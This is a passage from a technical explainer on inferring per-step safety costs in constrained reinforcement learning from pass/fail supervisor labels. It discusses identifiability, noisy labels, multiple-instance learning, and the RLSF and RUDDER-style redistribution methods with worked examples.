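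Komarova finds the exact range of each weight by eliminating the others one at a time. In the example, $c_x$ must be above 0.75 and no more than $3-c_y$. Both can hold only if $3-c_y>0.75$, which means $c_y<2.25$. Since $c_y$ must also be above 1.5, its range is $1.5<c_y<2.25$. The separate ranges overstate the ambiguity, because some pairs of values drawn from them violate the constraints. For example, $c_x=1$ and $c_y=2.2$ would give the trajectory x, y a cost of 3.2, but the supervisor accepted that trajectory, so its cost can be at most 3.

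Slack is more harmful than a change of scale or a shift because it can change which policies satisfy the constraint on expected cost. With a change of scale or a shift, the budget changes along with the costs, so the constraint stays the same, at least without discounting. Suppose a policy produces y, y, y half the time and a single x otherwise. Its true expected cost is $(6+1)/2=3.5$, which is over the budget of 3. A learner that had learned $c_y=1.6$ would calculate $(4.8+1)/2=2.9$ and allow the policy, even though the learned costs predict every label correctly.

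### When a supervisor's mistakes carry information

As with comparisons of trajectories, random errors can make labels more informative. Suppose the supervisor's chance of accepting a trajectory follows a logistic curve in the remaining budget:

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r/s}},\qquad r=b-\sum_i n_i c_i .$$

The number $s$ measures how erratic the supervisor is. If the learner knows that $s=1$, it can remove both the slack and the scale ambiguity by collecting many labels for each trajectory and working out $r$ from the share of acceptances. In the example, the supervisor accepts x 88% of the time, so $r=2$, and accepts x, x 73% of the time, so $r=1$. The additional x therefore costs 1, and the budget is 3. An acceptance rate of 73% for y alone shows that y costs 2.

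This gives the same linear equations as the total-cost case, except that acceptance rates reveal the remaining budget instead of the total. The shift therefore remains when all episodes have the same length. If all drives had two steps, the learner would find $r=1$ for x, x, $r=0$ for x, y and $r=-1$ for y, y. Costs of 1 and 2 with a budget of 3 fit these values, and so do costs of 0 and 1 with a budget of 1. One drive that the learner knows has zero cost would remove this ambiguity, since its acceptance rate reveals the budget.

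The method works well only near the budget. With $s=1$, the supervisor rejects about one drive in 22,000 when 10 units remain and one in 163,000 when 12 remain, so telling the two cases apart takes very many labels. The errors must also be independent, because a passenger who repeats yesterday's verdict from memory provides no new information.

The benefit also depends on knowing the form of the noise. If the curve is logistic but its scale $s$ is unknown, doubling the costs, the budget and $s$ leaves every acceptance rate unchanged. The lecture notes *Identification in Econometrics* derive the same result for normally distributed errors with an unknown spread $\sigma$. The probability of a "yes" depends on the weights $\beta$ only through $\beta/\sigma$, so the data determine the ratios of the weights but not their size. In the example, the learner would still learn that y costs exactly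 twice as much as x.

The learner can still recover that ratio without knowing the shape of the curve, provided that the curve is the same for all trajectories and falls strictly as the total rises. The acceptance rates for y and for x, x are then equal, so their totals must be equal too. When two rates differ, they only rank the totals, as noise-free comparisons do.

If the supervisor's errors can vary from one trajectory to another, the labels reveal much less. The econometrician Charles Manski developed an approach that assumes only that the median error is zero for every trajectory. An acceptance rate of at least one half then means that the total is within the budget, and the exact rate gives no further information. Two trajectories with acceptance rates of 90% and 60% therefore give the learner the same inequalities as two error-free acceptances. Komarova's polyhedron relies on this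 zero-median assumption.

If the learner assumes only that the errors average zero, labels do not determine even the ratios of the costs. *Identification in Econometrics* explains that any proposed costs can reproduce the observed rates if the errors are chosen to fit. For example, a drive with an acceptance rate of 88% could be over the budget by 1 if the supervisor underestimates its total by 2 in 88% of judgements and overestimates it by about 14.7 in the rest, since these errors average zero.

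A learner that assumes a specific curve will usually return a single answer anyway. In a simulation by Komarova, the errors had a median of zero but depended on the characteristics. Logistic and normal models gave estimates inside the region of weights that fit the data, but far from the weights that had generated it. Low and colleagues' baseline also assumes a logistic curve, with its steepness fixed at 1. If the labels contain no errors, increasing the costs and the budget keeps making its predictions more confident and improving the fit, however large they get. The size of the learned costs then depends partly on when training stops.

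Noise creates a further difficulty for trajectories that land exactly on the budget, which in the example are (x, x, x) and (x, y). If errors are symmetric, the supervisor accepts each of them half the time, so chance decides which label is in the majority in any finite sample. The two majorities can combine in four ways, and each combination fits a different region of costs. All four regions meet at the true costs, but a learner that uses only majorities ends up in one of them at random, however large the sample. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, prove that when characteristics are discrete, standard estimators likewise converge to a region drawn at random from a finite collection.

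An experimenter can sometimes restore the scale without relying on the supervisor's mistakes. One-bit measurements of a signal, which record only whether each weighted sum of its entries is positive, also lose its overall size. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) shows that adding suitable known amounts to the sums before taking the sign makes the size recoverable. The method needs a number of measurements proportional to $1/\delta^2$ to estimate the size to within $\delta$. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) describes these additions, called dither, as artificial noise that the experimenter designs and can use in the reconstruction.

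For the electric car from the first section, the experimenter could drain a measured amount of energy before each drive. The label would change from accepted to rejected once the drained amount exceeded the energy that the drive would otherwise have left in the battery. In the x and y example, the label of y would change just above 1, so one unit of budget remained. A passenger's sense of danger has no comparable unit, so an experimenter could not add known amounts of it.

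### Checkpoint labels

If the supervisor accepts a drive after step 20 and rejects it after step 40, the total first exceeded the budget somewhere in steps 21 to 40. Further assumptions can narrow the interval. In the benchmarks of Low and colleagues, each step costs either 0 or 1 and the budget is 25, so no drive can exceed the budget before step 26. This would narrow the interval to steps 26 to 40, but their method isn't given this information and has only the wider interval.

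Checkpoints are most useful when all episodes have the same length. Suppose every drive in the x and y example has four steps, with $c_x=1$ and $b=3$. Each drive costs at least 4, so the supervisor rejects them all, and the final labels are consistent with a cost for y of 1 or of 100. If the supervisor also labels the prefix after every step, the learner sees all five trajectories in the table and obtains the full set of inequalities. These still allow any $c_y$ above 1.5 and up to 2, because a label for a prefix is the same as a label for a shorter trajectory.

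Checkpoints also expose the shift, because they test prefixes of different lengths against the same budget. With $k=1$, the costs become 2 and 3, and the budget for four-step drives becomes 7. These values predict every final label correctly, but the prefix y, y, which the supervisor rejects, would pass with a total of 6. Checkpoints can still leave another form of the ambiguity. If the car never returns to its start state, adding the same constant to the budget and to the cost of every action in that state changes no prefix label, since every prefix includes the first step.

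In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such data are called interval-censored. They arise when an inspector checks at set times whether the event has occurred. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, gives a method for estimating the distribution of event times without assuming its shape. He shows that the likelihood, which measures how well a distribution fits the data, does not depend on how probability is spread within an interval. The data can therefore determine at most the total probability of each interval.

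Suppose the supervisor accepts 100 drives after step 20 and rejects 60 of them after step 40. The labels fit equally well whether all 60 exceeded the budget at step 21 or three did so at each step from 21 to 40. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time*, which uses Turnbull's method, draws a straight line between the ends of an interval. The line is a convenient approximation, but the data provide no evidence that the violations were spread evenly.

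The supervisor can reveal more by labeling different drives at different steps. Suppose the same policy produces another set of drives, and the supervisor labels those after step 30. The share accepted there shows how the 60% divides between steps 21 to 30 and steps 31 to 40. If the checkpoints across the whole set cover every step, the learner could work out the distribution of crossing times even with only a few labels per drive.

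However, this describes the drives as a group. Suppose one drive crossed the budget somewhere in steps 21 to 40 and another somewhere in steps 31 to 50. Turnbull's estimate from these two drives puts all the probability on the overlap, steps 31 to 40, although the first drive may have crossed at step 25.

The timing of the checkpoints must also be unrelated to the crossing time. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* lists this among the method's important assumptions. For example, a passenger who looks up from a book whenever the driving feels dangerous violates this assumption.

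### What more varied trajectories could reveal

In the x and y example, the range of possible costs for y is wide because only a few steps fit within the budget of 3. If the budget were 30, with the same step costs, the supervisor would accept fifteen y steps but reject fifteen y steps plus one x step. A learner that knows the budget and the cost of x could then infer that y costs more than 29/15, or about 1.93, and at most 2. The range shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.07 because the learner can compare more combinations close to the limit when many small steps fit within the budget.

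A quantity that varies continuously can remove the slack altogether. Suppose x can last any length of time and costs 1 per second. The supervisor accepts up to 3 seconds of x alone, but only up to 1 second of x after a y. The learner can conclude that $3c_x=b$ and $c_y+c_x=b$, so y costs exactly twice as much as a second of x. Only the scale remains unknown. As Komarova recounts, Manski proved in 1985 that the weights are identifiable up to scale if no characteristic is redundant and at least one characteristic with a non-zero weight can take any real value, whatever the values of the others. In the driving example, the duration only needs to vary around the points where the label changes.

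A label is useful when it would differ among the remaining candidates. Suppose the learner knows that $c_x=1$ and $b=3$ and has seen (x, y) pass and (x, x, y) fail, so that $1<c_y\le 2$. Either label for (y, y) would then remove half of this range. The label for (y, y, y) would remove nothing, because that sequence fails for every $c_y$ in the range.

Well-chosen trajectories can also show that no additive cost fits the labels. Suppose the supervisor accepts a trajectory that takes step x twice and another that takes step y twice. Under an additive cost, a trajectory that takes each step once must also be within the budget, because its total is the average of the other two. If the supervisor rejects it, they either made a mistake or object to the combination itself. Komarova found such contradictions in data on whether married women take paid work, where no set of weights satisfied all the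 estimated inequalities. One of her remedies is to look for the weights that violate the fewest inequalities.

Some costs cannot be recovered even with labels for every possible trajectory. If a single collision costs more than the whole budget $b$, every drive that includes one fails. The labels then show only that a collision costs more than $b$, and they are equally consistent with a cost just above $b$ and one a thousand times larger.

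## What a label that some step was unsafe reveals

The any-unsafe rule is the budget rule with a budget of 0, because a total of non-negative costs is above 0 exactly when at least one of them is. Each unsafe step then costs more than the whole budget, like the collision at the end of the previous section, so the labels don't show how serious the step was. For the pothole drive, costs of 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 give the same label to the whole drive and to every part of it. A learner can recover at most whether each kind of step is safe (a cost of 0) or unsafe (a cost above 0).

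### Deducing which steps were unsafe

Suppose there are four kinds of step, p, q, r and s, and the supervisor makes no mistakes.

| Trajectory | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| p, q | Accepted | p and q are both safe |
| p, r | Rejected | r is unsafe, because p is safe |
| p, r, s | Rejected | Nothing about s, because r already explains the rejection |

A trajectory that contains s but not r would show whether s is safe. But if s never occurs without r, the supervisor rejects every trajectory that contains s, whether or not s is safe, so no number of labels can distinguish the two cases.

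A step is cleared if it occurs in at least one accepted trajectory. In general, the labels determine the status of every step exactly when each uncleared step is the only uncleared step in some rejected trajectory. Marking every uncleared step unsafe always fits the labels. If an uncleared step shares each of its trajectories with another uncleared step, marking it safe instead also fits the labels, because each of those trajectories still contains a step marked unsafe. If it is the only uncleared step in some rejected trajectory, it must be unsafe, because every other step in that trajectory is safe. In the example, r is the only uncleared step in some rejected trajectory, but s is not.

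Labels for two-step segments can show whether the return is unsafe, which labels for whole drives cannot do because every complete pothole drive that includes a crossing also includes a return. The supervisor accepts the first segment of the drive, which contains only ordinary lane-keeping, so lane-keeping is safe. The supervisor rejects the third, which contains the return and more lane-keeping, so the return must be unsafe. The supervisor also rejects the second, which contains the crossing and the passing of the pothole, but this shows only that at least one of the two is unsafe.

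These deductions are valid only if the recorded details of a step determine whether it is safe. If the state does not record ice, an accepted drive on a dry road does not show that the same braking is safe on an icy one.

### Multiple-instance learning

Machine learning researchers call this problem multiple-instance learning. The data are bags of several members, and only the bags have labels. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its members is. One early application was drug discovery, where a molecule can take many shapes and binds to a receptor if at least one of them fits. Here the trajectory or segment is the bag, its steps are the members, and "positive" means unsafe.

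Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, prove that a learner can identify the positive members if every negative member sometimes appears in a negative bag. For safety labels, this means that every safe step, when it occurs, must lie in an accepted trajectory with probability at least some fixed $\gamma>0$. In their example of a failure, spoons and forks always appear together in a collection of photographs, so labels for whole photographs don't show which of the two objects is the spoon.

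This condition is weaker than the one above because the learner is allowed to know that it holds. If two unsafe steps always occur together, the labels are equally consistent with only one of them being unsafe. But a learner that knows every safe step is eventually accepted can combine that assumption with the labels and conclude, after enough rejections, that both steps are unsafe.

Long segments make $\gamma$ small. Doran and Ray show that $\gamma=\rho^{\,n-1}$ when steps are drawn independently, where $\rho$ is the share of steps that are safe and $n$ is the length of the segment. If 99% of steps are safe, a safe step lies in an accepted segment 91% of the time when segments have 10 steps, 37% of the time when they have 100, and about once in 23,000 appearances when they have 1,000. The number of labelled steps their theorem requires grows slightly faster than $1/\gamma$. In real driving,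 $\gamma$ is larger than this formula gives, because unsafe steps tend to cluster and so leave more segments free of them.

Even when the labels contain enough information, a model can predict them well without learning much about the members. Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, compared several neural networks on bags of images. They measured how well each network ranks positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that mixes information from all members before making a prediction reached 0.96 on bags but only 0.54 on members. A network that scores each member from its own features and then takes a weighted combination of those scores reached 0.95 on both.

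Jang and Kwon also give theorems stating that mixing networks cannot learn about members, and neither can networks that extract features with a recurrent layer, which carries information from one member to the next. These theorems are weaker evidence than the experiment because they define the error on a member by comparing the prediction with the label of its bag. A model that correctly recognises a safe step in a rejected trajectory would therefore count as wrong.

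A model may also need memory, because the value of a step can depend on earlier steps. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) studies such tasks, treating each trajectory as a bag of steps. In one task, entering a treasure zone earns a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. A model that scores each position separately cannot represent this rule. The paper's recurrent models could, and it reports that they reconstructed the rewards accurately. However, they were trained on exact totals, not on labels that only indicate whether any step was unsafe.

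Early and colleagues also tried a network that predicts the total for a whole sequence, and used the change in its prediction from one prefix to the next as the reward for the added step. These rewards were often poor. The researchers suggest this is because training involved only the total, never the rewards. Their improved networks output a reward at every step and learn from the error in the sum of those rewards.

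### RLSF: turning segment labels into step labels

Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), alternates between two stages. In the first, the current policy generates trajectories, and the supervisor labels the segments of some of them by the any-unsafe rule. In the second, a neural network uses all the labels collected so far to learn which steps are unsafe, and a standard constrained algorithm improves the policy using the network's output as the cost.

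Let $v_t$ be the network's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment passes only if all its steps are safe, so its estimated probability of acceptance is the product $\prod_t v_t$. The natural way to train the network is to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$-\sum_t\log v_t\ \text{ for an accepted segment},\qquad -\log\Big(1-\prod_t v_t\Big)\ \text{ for a rejected one}.$$

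This loss is consistent with the logic of the labels. It reaches its minimum of 0 on error-free data only if the network gives every step of an accepted segment a probability of 1 and at least one step of each rejected segment a probability of 0.

The product becomes tiny in long segments. Even if every step has a 90% chance of being safe, the product over 500 steps is about $10^{-23}$, so the network already predicts with near certainty that the supervisor will reject the segment. If the supervisor does reject it, the loss barely changes with any single $v_t$ and gives almost no indication of which step was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues tried a few training steps with this loss on whole trajectories. The gradients, which determine how training changes the network, started out large and then quickly vanished or exploded.

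They therefore replace $1-\prod_t v_t$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with $\prod_t(1-v_t)$, the probability that all of them are. The loss for a rejected segment becomes $-\sum_t\log(1-v_t)$, so each step receives the label of its segment. In their test, the gradients of this loss remained stable.

The second probability never exceeds the first, so the replacement loss is never below the original loss. Chirra and colleagues present this as a guarantee that a small replacement loss implies a small original loss. However, the true answer, which assigns exactly 1 to every safe step and 0 to every unsafe one, can have an infinite replacement loss. Its original loss is 0, but any safe step in a rejected segment makes the replacement loss include the logarithm of $1-1$.

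To find the answer that minimises the replacement loss, take a step that occurs $d_g$ times in accepted segments and $d_b$ times in rejected ones. It contributes $-d_g\log v-d_b\log(1-v)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v^*=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}.$$

With the cutoff at one half, a safe step seen 30 times in accepted segments and 40 times in rejected ones scores $30/70\approx 0.43$, and RLSF wrongly gives it a cost of 1. The learned costs can also contradict the labels. If each of the three trajectories in the example above occurs equally often, p scores 1/3. The trajectory p, q then has a learned cost of 1, although the supervisor accepted it.

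More labels don't correct this error if they come from the same policy and segments of the same length, because the score stays near 0.43. If steps are independent and 99% of them are safe, every safe step scores below one half once segments have 70 steps or more, and RLSF would mark everything as unsafe. A change in the policy can help. If the car begins to drive more safely and the step appears in another 20 accepted segments, its score rises to $50/90\approx0.56$ and RLSF marks it as safe.

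Doran and Ray also give each member the label of its bag, but the rule in their theorem picks a classifier that agrees with every accepted label and, among those, disagrees with the fewest rejected labels. Finding such a classifier can be computationally intractable for some kinds of model. When each step has its own score, the rule marks a step as safe after a single acceptance, so one mistaken acceptance clears an unsafe step. Suppose that the supervisor wrongly accepts 5% of the segments that contain a certain unsafe step. The step's score settles near 0.05, so RLSF still marks it as unsafe, whereas Doran and Ray's rule eventually marks it as safe. A cutoff between the supervisor's error rate and the lowest score of any safe step would avoid both marking unsafe steps as safe and marking safe steps as unsafe, but the learner usually knows neither number.

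Ranking steps by their scores can thus be more reliable than classifying them with a threshold of one half. Doran and Ray prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary supervised learning from such labels can rank positive members above negative ones, and they report that experiments on 55 data sets support this.

### Why the errors lean towards caution

If the supervisor follows the any-unsafe rule without mistakes, an unsafe step never occurs in an accepted segment. Its $d_g$ is 0, its score is 0, and RLSF always marks it as unsafe. The only possible errors are safe steps marked as unsafe. With $C^*$ as the learned cost, Chirra and colleagues write the resulting bias for a policy $\pi$ as

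$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{C(s_t,a_t)=0,\ d_b>d_g\}\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, and $d_b$ and $d_g$ belong to the step $(s_t,a_t)$. The right-hand side is the expected number of visits to wrongly marked steps, with later visits discounted, and it cannot be negative. A policy whose expected learned cost is within the budget therefore also has a true expected cost within the budget.

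Besides error-free labels, this guarantee requires true costs of at most 1 per step. The pothole drive has a true total of 6, but RLSF can assign it a learned cost of only 3 if it marks just the three unsafe steps. The drive would then wrongly appear to stay within a budget of 5. Every step that the new policy may take must also occur in the labelled data, since the score is otherwise 0 divided by 0. The neural network guesses a score for any missing step, and the guess may be too high or too low. The network must also come close to the optimal score everywhere, which is hard for a rare unsafe step that looks much like common safe ones.

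To improve coverage, RLSF sends a trajectory to the supervisor only if it contains at least a set number of states that no labelled trajectory has included. Chirra and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the network's uncertainty. But the rule does little to correct steps that RLSF has wrongly marked as unsafe. A state seen only in rejected segments no longer counts as new, so a trajectory that would show that the state is safe may never reach the supervisor.

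The learned cost adds to this problem. A policy avoids regions wrongly marked as unsafe, so it collects no new labels there that could correct the mistake. If it enters a region wrongly marked as safe, the unsafe labels it receives correct the error. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of feedback, or roughly two rounds, policies became too cautious. They propose that this loop and the loss of older labels were together the reason. They also tried raising the budget by a fixed amount to offset the bias, and larger increases gave better performance in a task with a simulated car. However, the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, which nobody can calculate in advance.

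### What happens with budget labels

The argument for caution fails when the supervisor tolerates some unsafe steps. Suppose an unsafe step costs 1, the budget is 25, and the training policy takes this step ten times per drive and incurs no other cost. The supervisor accepts every drive, so the step scores 1 and RLSF gives it a cost of 0. If a new policy took the step 100 times per drive, each drive's learned cost would still be 0, but its true cost would be 100. Once the policy drives this way, rejections lower the step's score, but they also lower the scores of all the harmless steps in the same drives. The learned cost can then be too high or too low, so it is no longer an upper bound.

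Low and colleagues labeled their benchmark data by checking whether the total cost stayed within 25, so their comparison apparently ran RLSF on labels that its guarantee doesn't cover. RLSF still kept its average cost within the limit in seven of the eight tasks in their main table.

### RLSF's own experiments

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks and three simulated driving scenarios. A script, not a human, generated all the labels from the simulator's true cost. Seven of the benchmark tasks had a budget of 0, and the script gave one label to each episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. The other four had budgets of 35 or 40, and the script labelled every step.

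In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for circling but must not cross either of two boundary lines. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a simulated runner must stay below a speed limit. In the Goal tasks, a robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm that received the true cost. The RLSF figures are averages over six runs, while the PPO-Lagrangian figures come from its best run.

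| Task | Steps per label | Reward: RLSF | Reward: true cost known | Safety: RLSF | Safety: true cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps unsafe | 0.4% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Point Goal | 1 | 24.7 | 26.2 | Cost 35.1, budget 40 | Cost 34.2 |
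| Car Goal | 1 | 24.3 | 27.4 | Cost 41.3, budget 40 | Cost 41.7 |

The results with whole-episode labels are impressive given how few labels RLSF used, on average about 890 for Point Circle and 4,170 for Walker2d. RLSF earned less reward than the algorithm with the true cost, as one would expect if RLSF marks some safe steps as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues plotted the learned cost for Point Circle against the true cost and found that it was a slight overestimate.

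These tasks suit the method, though. Whether a step is unsafe depends on a simple quantity such as position or speed, and a policy that learns to stay within the limit produces whole episodes that the supervisor accepts, which show which states are safe. The experiments also use a budget of 0, which makes the any-unsafe label the same as the budget label, so they don't show what happens when the two differ.

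In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, and most steps of a rejected episode are harmless. Chirra and colleagues found that longer segments in Point Goal led to a much larger overestimate and a significant drop in performance. In the driving scenarios, a random policy was so unsafe that the supervisor would have rejected every long segment, leaving nothing to learn from. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels in all of these tasks, which removes the credit assignment problem but requires far more labeling. Point Goal needed labels for about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million steps, which a script can label but a person could not.

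The transfer experiment tests whether the learned cost is useful beyond the policies that produced it. Chirra and colleagues trained the cost with a simple robot called Point, then froze the cost and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control. The cost network received only information about the surroundings, such as distances to boundaries and obstacles, and none about the robot's own motion.

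| Task for Doggo | Cost used in training | Reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | True cost | 2.69 | 0.63% of steps unsafe |
| Circle | Learned with Point | 2.00 | 0.18% |
| Goal | True cost | 1.45 | Cost 40.9, budget 40 |
| Goal | Learned with Point | 1.20 | Cost 37.3 |

In both tasks, Doggo was at least as safe with the transferred cost but earned somewhat less reward, although the differences are uncertain with only three runs each. A cost that only described Point's habits would probably not have worked for a robot that moves so differently. The experimenters made transfer easier by limiting the cost's inputs to the surroundings, which the true costs in these tasks depend on. Only the Circle result is evidence about credit assignment, because RLSF learned the Circle cost from one label per episode and the Goal cost from a label for every step.

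## Return decomposition: spreading a known total over the steps

RLSF gives each step the label of its whole segment. Return decomposition instead divides a trajectory's total among its steps. If the supervisor gives only pass/fail labels, the total is 0 for an accepted trajectory and 1 for a rejected one. The steps' shares then add up to 1 for every rejected trajectory, however large its hidden costs were.

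### Credits from successive predictions

*RUDDER* introduced the standard mechanism. A neural network reads the trajectory one step at a time and predicts the final total after each step. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type that carries a memory from one step to the next. Let $h_t$ be its prediction after step $t$ and $C$ the reported total. For steps numbered from 0 to $T$, the credits are

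$$\tilde c_t=h_t-h_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \tilde c_T=h_T-h_{T-1}+(C-h_T),\qquad h_{-1}=0 .$$

The differences add up to the last prediction, $h_T$, so adding the correction $C-h_T$ brings the sum to $C$. RUDDER adds the correction as an extra reward after the last step, which gives the same sum. The table shows this calculation for a rejected trajectory with four steps and a total of 1.

| Predictions | Differences | Correction | Credits |
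|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 0, 0, 0 | −6 | 7, 0, 0, −6 |

The credits in every row add up to 1, even though only the first model's predictions depend on what happens in the trajectory. The first step's credit also includes the model's baseline prediction for trajectories in general, because the prediction before that step counts as 0. If the supervisor rejected 60% of the training drives, a harmless first step would get a credit of about 0.6.

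A network can also predict totals well and still credit the wrong steps. If the state includes a damage counter, the network can ignore the drive and read the counter at the end. RUDDER calls this the explaining-away problem and addresses it by giving the network the differences between successive steps and training it to predict the total at every step, not only the last.

### What a perfect predictor would measure

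RUDDER is designed to speed up learning from delayed rewards. When a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, a learner needs many episodes to connect the two. If each action's credit already includes all its expected later effects, the learner can compare actions by averaging their immediate credits. The RUDDER paper proves that credits have this property exactly when the expected credit of a step equals the change in the expected total under the current policy.

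In the pothole drive, these ideal credits differ from the true costs, which are 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0. Suppose the car crosses into the oncoming lane at the third step in half of its drives, and then always passes the pothole and returns. In the other half, it stays in its lane and every step has a cost of 0. The expected total for the whole drive is 3 during the first two steps. At the third step, it rises to 6 if the car crosses and falls to 0 if it does not.

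| Drive | True costs | Ideal credits |
|---|---|---|
| Car crosses | 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Car stays in its lane | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, −3, 0, 0, 0 |

At the third step, the credits of the two actions differ by 6, the amount that the decision to cross adds to the total. A policy learner needs this difference. But the credits also assign 3 to ordinary lane-keeping and 0 to the return, although the return has a true cost of 1. If the car learned to cross in only one drive out of ten, the credits for a crossing drive would become 0.6, 0, 5.4, 0, 0, 0, while the true costs would stay the same.

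In tests on 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than a standard algorithm in 32 and reached higher final scores in 29. Its developers warn that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards, because any change in prediction error from one step to the next is counted as credit.

### Other ways to choose a split

Uniform redistribution spreads a trajectory's total evenly over its steps, without trying to find the important ones. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) give each step the average total of the trajectories that contain it, and describe this as "non-committal" credit assignment. If the four-step example is the only trajectory, dividing its total by its length gives each step 0.25.

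With more trajectories, the averaged credits no longer add up to each trajectory's total. Suppose the supervisor rejects p, q, r, s and accepts p, q, s, t, and the data contain both equally often. Then p, q and s each get $(0.25+0)/2=0.125$, r gets 0.25 and t gets 0. The credits add up to 0.625 for the rejected trajectory and 0.375 for the accepted one, instead of 1 and 0. Non-negative costs that match both totals would have to be 0 for p, q, s and t, and 1 for r.

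For pass/fail labels, this average contains the same information as RLSF's score. Before we divide by the length, the averages for p and r are 0.5 and 1, the shares of their trajectories that the supervisor rejected. RLSF's scores for p and r are 0.5 and 0, the shares that the supervisor accepted.

To save computation, *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* estimates a trajectory's total from the scores of $K$ randomly chosen steps out of $T$, scaling their sum by $T/K$. On average, this adds a penalty to the ordinary squared error:

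$$\text{loss}=\text{squared error on the total}+T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{step scores})\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big).$$

The penalty favours scores that vary little within a trajectory. With $K=1$, the best fit is uniform redistribution, and with $K=T$ the penalty disappears. If the four-step trajectory were the only data and its steps were all different, any $K$ below 4 would give 0.25 to each step, while $K=4$ would allow every split that adds up to 1. The penalty therefore determines which split is chosen, as the penalty on large weights does in the proof by Zhang and colleagues. It suits costs that accumulate steadily better than costs that come from a single dangerous manoeuvre.

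In experiments with simulated robots and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the version with the penalty learned better policies than the version without it in most tasks, and it generally outperformed RUDDER. The robots' rewards depend on quantities such as distance travelled, which accumulate over many steps, so favouring smooth scores may have helped.

A split can train a good policy even when parts of it are inaccurate. Gangwani and colleagues tested theirs on a 50-by-50 grid where the agent must travel from one corner to the opposite one. The credits became reasonable along the diagonal route but remained imprecise in the other two corners, which the agent did not need to visit. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write code that computes features such as height and stability, then used these features to fit step rewards to episode totals. On some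 tasks, their policies did better than those trained on the true per-step reward. They attribute this to the learned reward including useful factors that the true reward omits.

### Redistribution-based Cost Inference

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, apply RUDDER's mechanism to safety costs. Their method, RCI, is offline, which means that it learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can neither collect new ones nor ask the supervisor for more labels. It has three stages:

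1. A supervisor marks the first unsafe step of each trajectory, and everything after it is cut off. The total is 1 if there was such a step and 0 otherwise.
2. An LSTM learns to predict the total, and the differences between its predictions, with the correction at the last step, become the step costs.
3. A constrained algorithm, BCQ-Lagrangian, trains a policy on these costs. It keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, because the data say little about any others.

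Gelo and colleagues prove that the redistribution leaves the constrained problem unchanged. Since the credits of every trajectory add up to its total, their expected sum is the same under every policy:

$$\sum_t\tilde c_t=C(\tau)\ \text{ for every }\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]\ \text{ for every }\pi .$$

The same policies therefore stay within the budget $d$. The Lagrangian $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]-\lambda(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-d)$, which combines reward and cost into one objective with a weight $\lambda$, is also unchanged.

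The proof does not use the accuracy of the LSTM, and Gelo and colleagues present this as a strength. But the theorem holds for every split of the total, so it cannot support treating the credits as estimates of the true costs. It applies equally to all four rows of the table above, including the model that always predicts 7.

Gelo and colleagues add that, with perfect prediction, each credit is exactly the amount by which a step raised the probability of an eventual violation. The predicted probabilities must be correct after every step, not just at the end. For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 need no correction because the last one is right, but they give credits of 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.6.

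The loss function that they give for the LSTM scores only the prediction for the complete trajectory, so it does not determine the earlier predictions. In their driving task, at least two very different models could fit every label:

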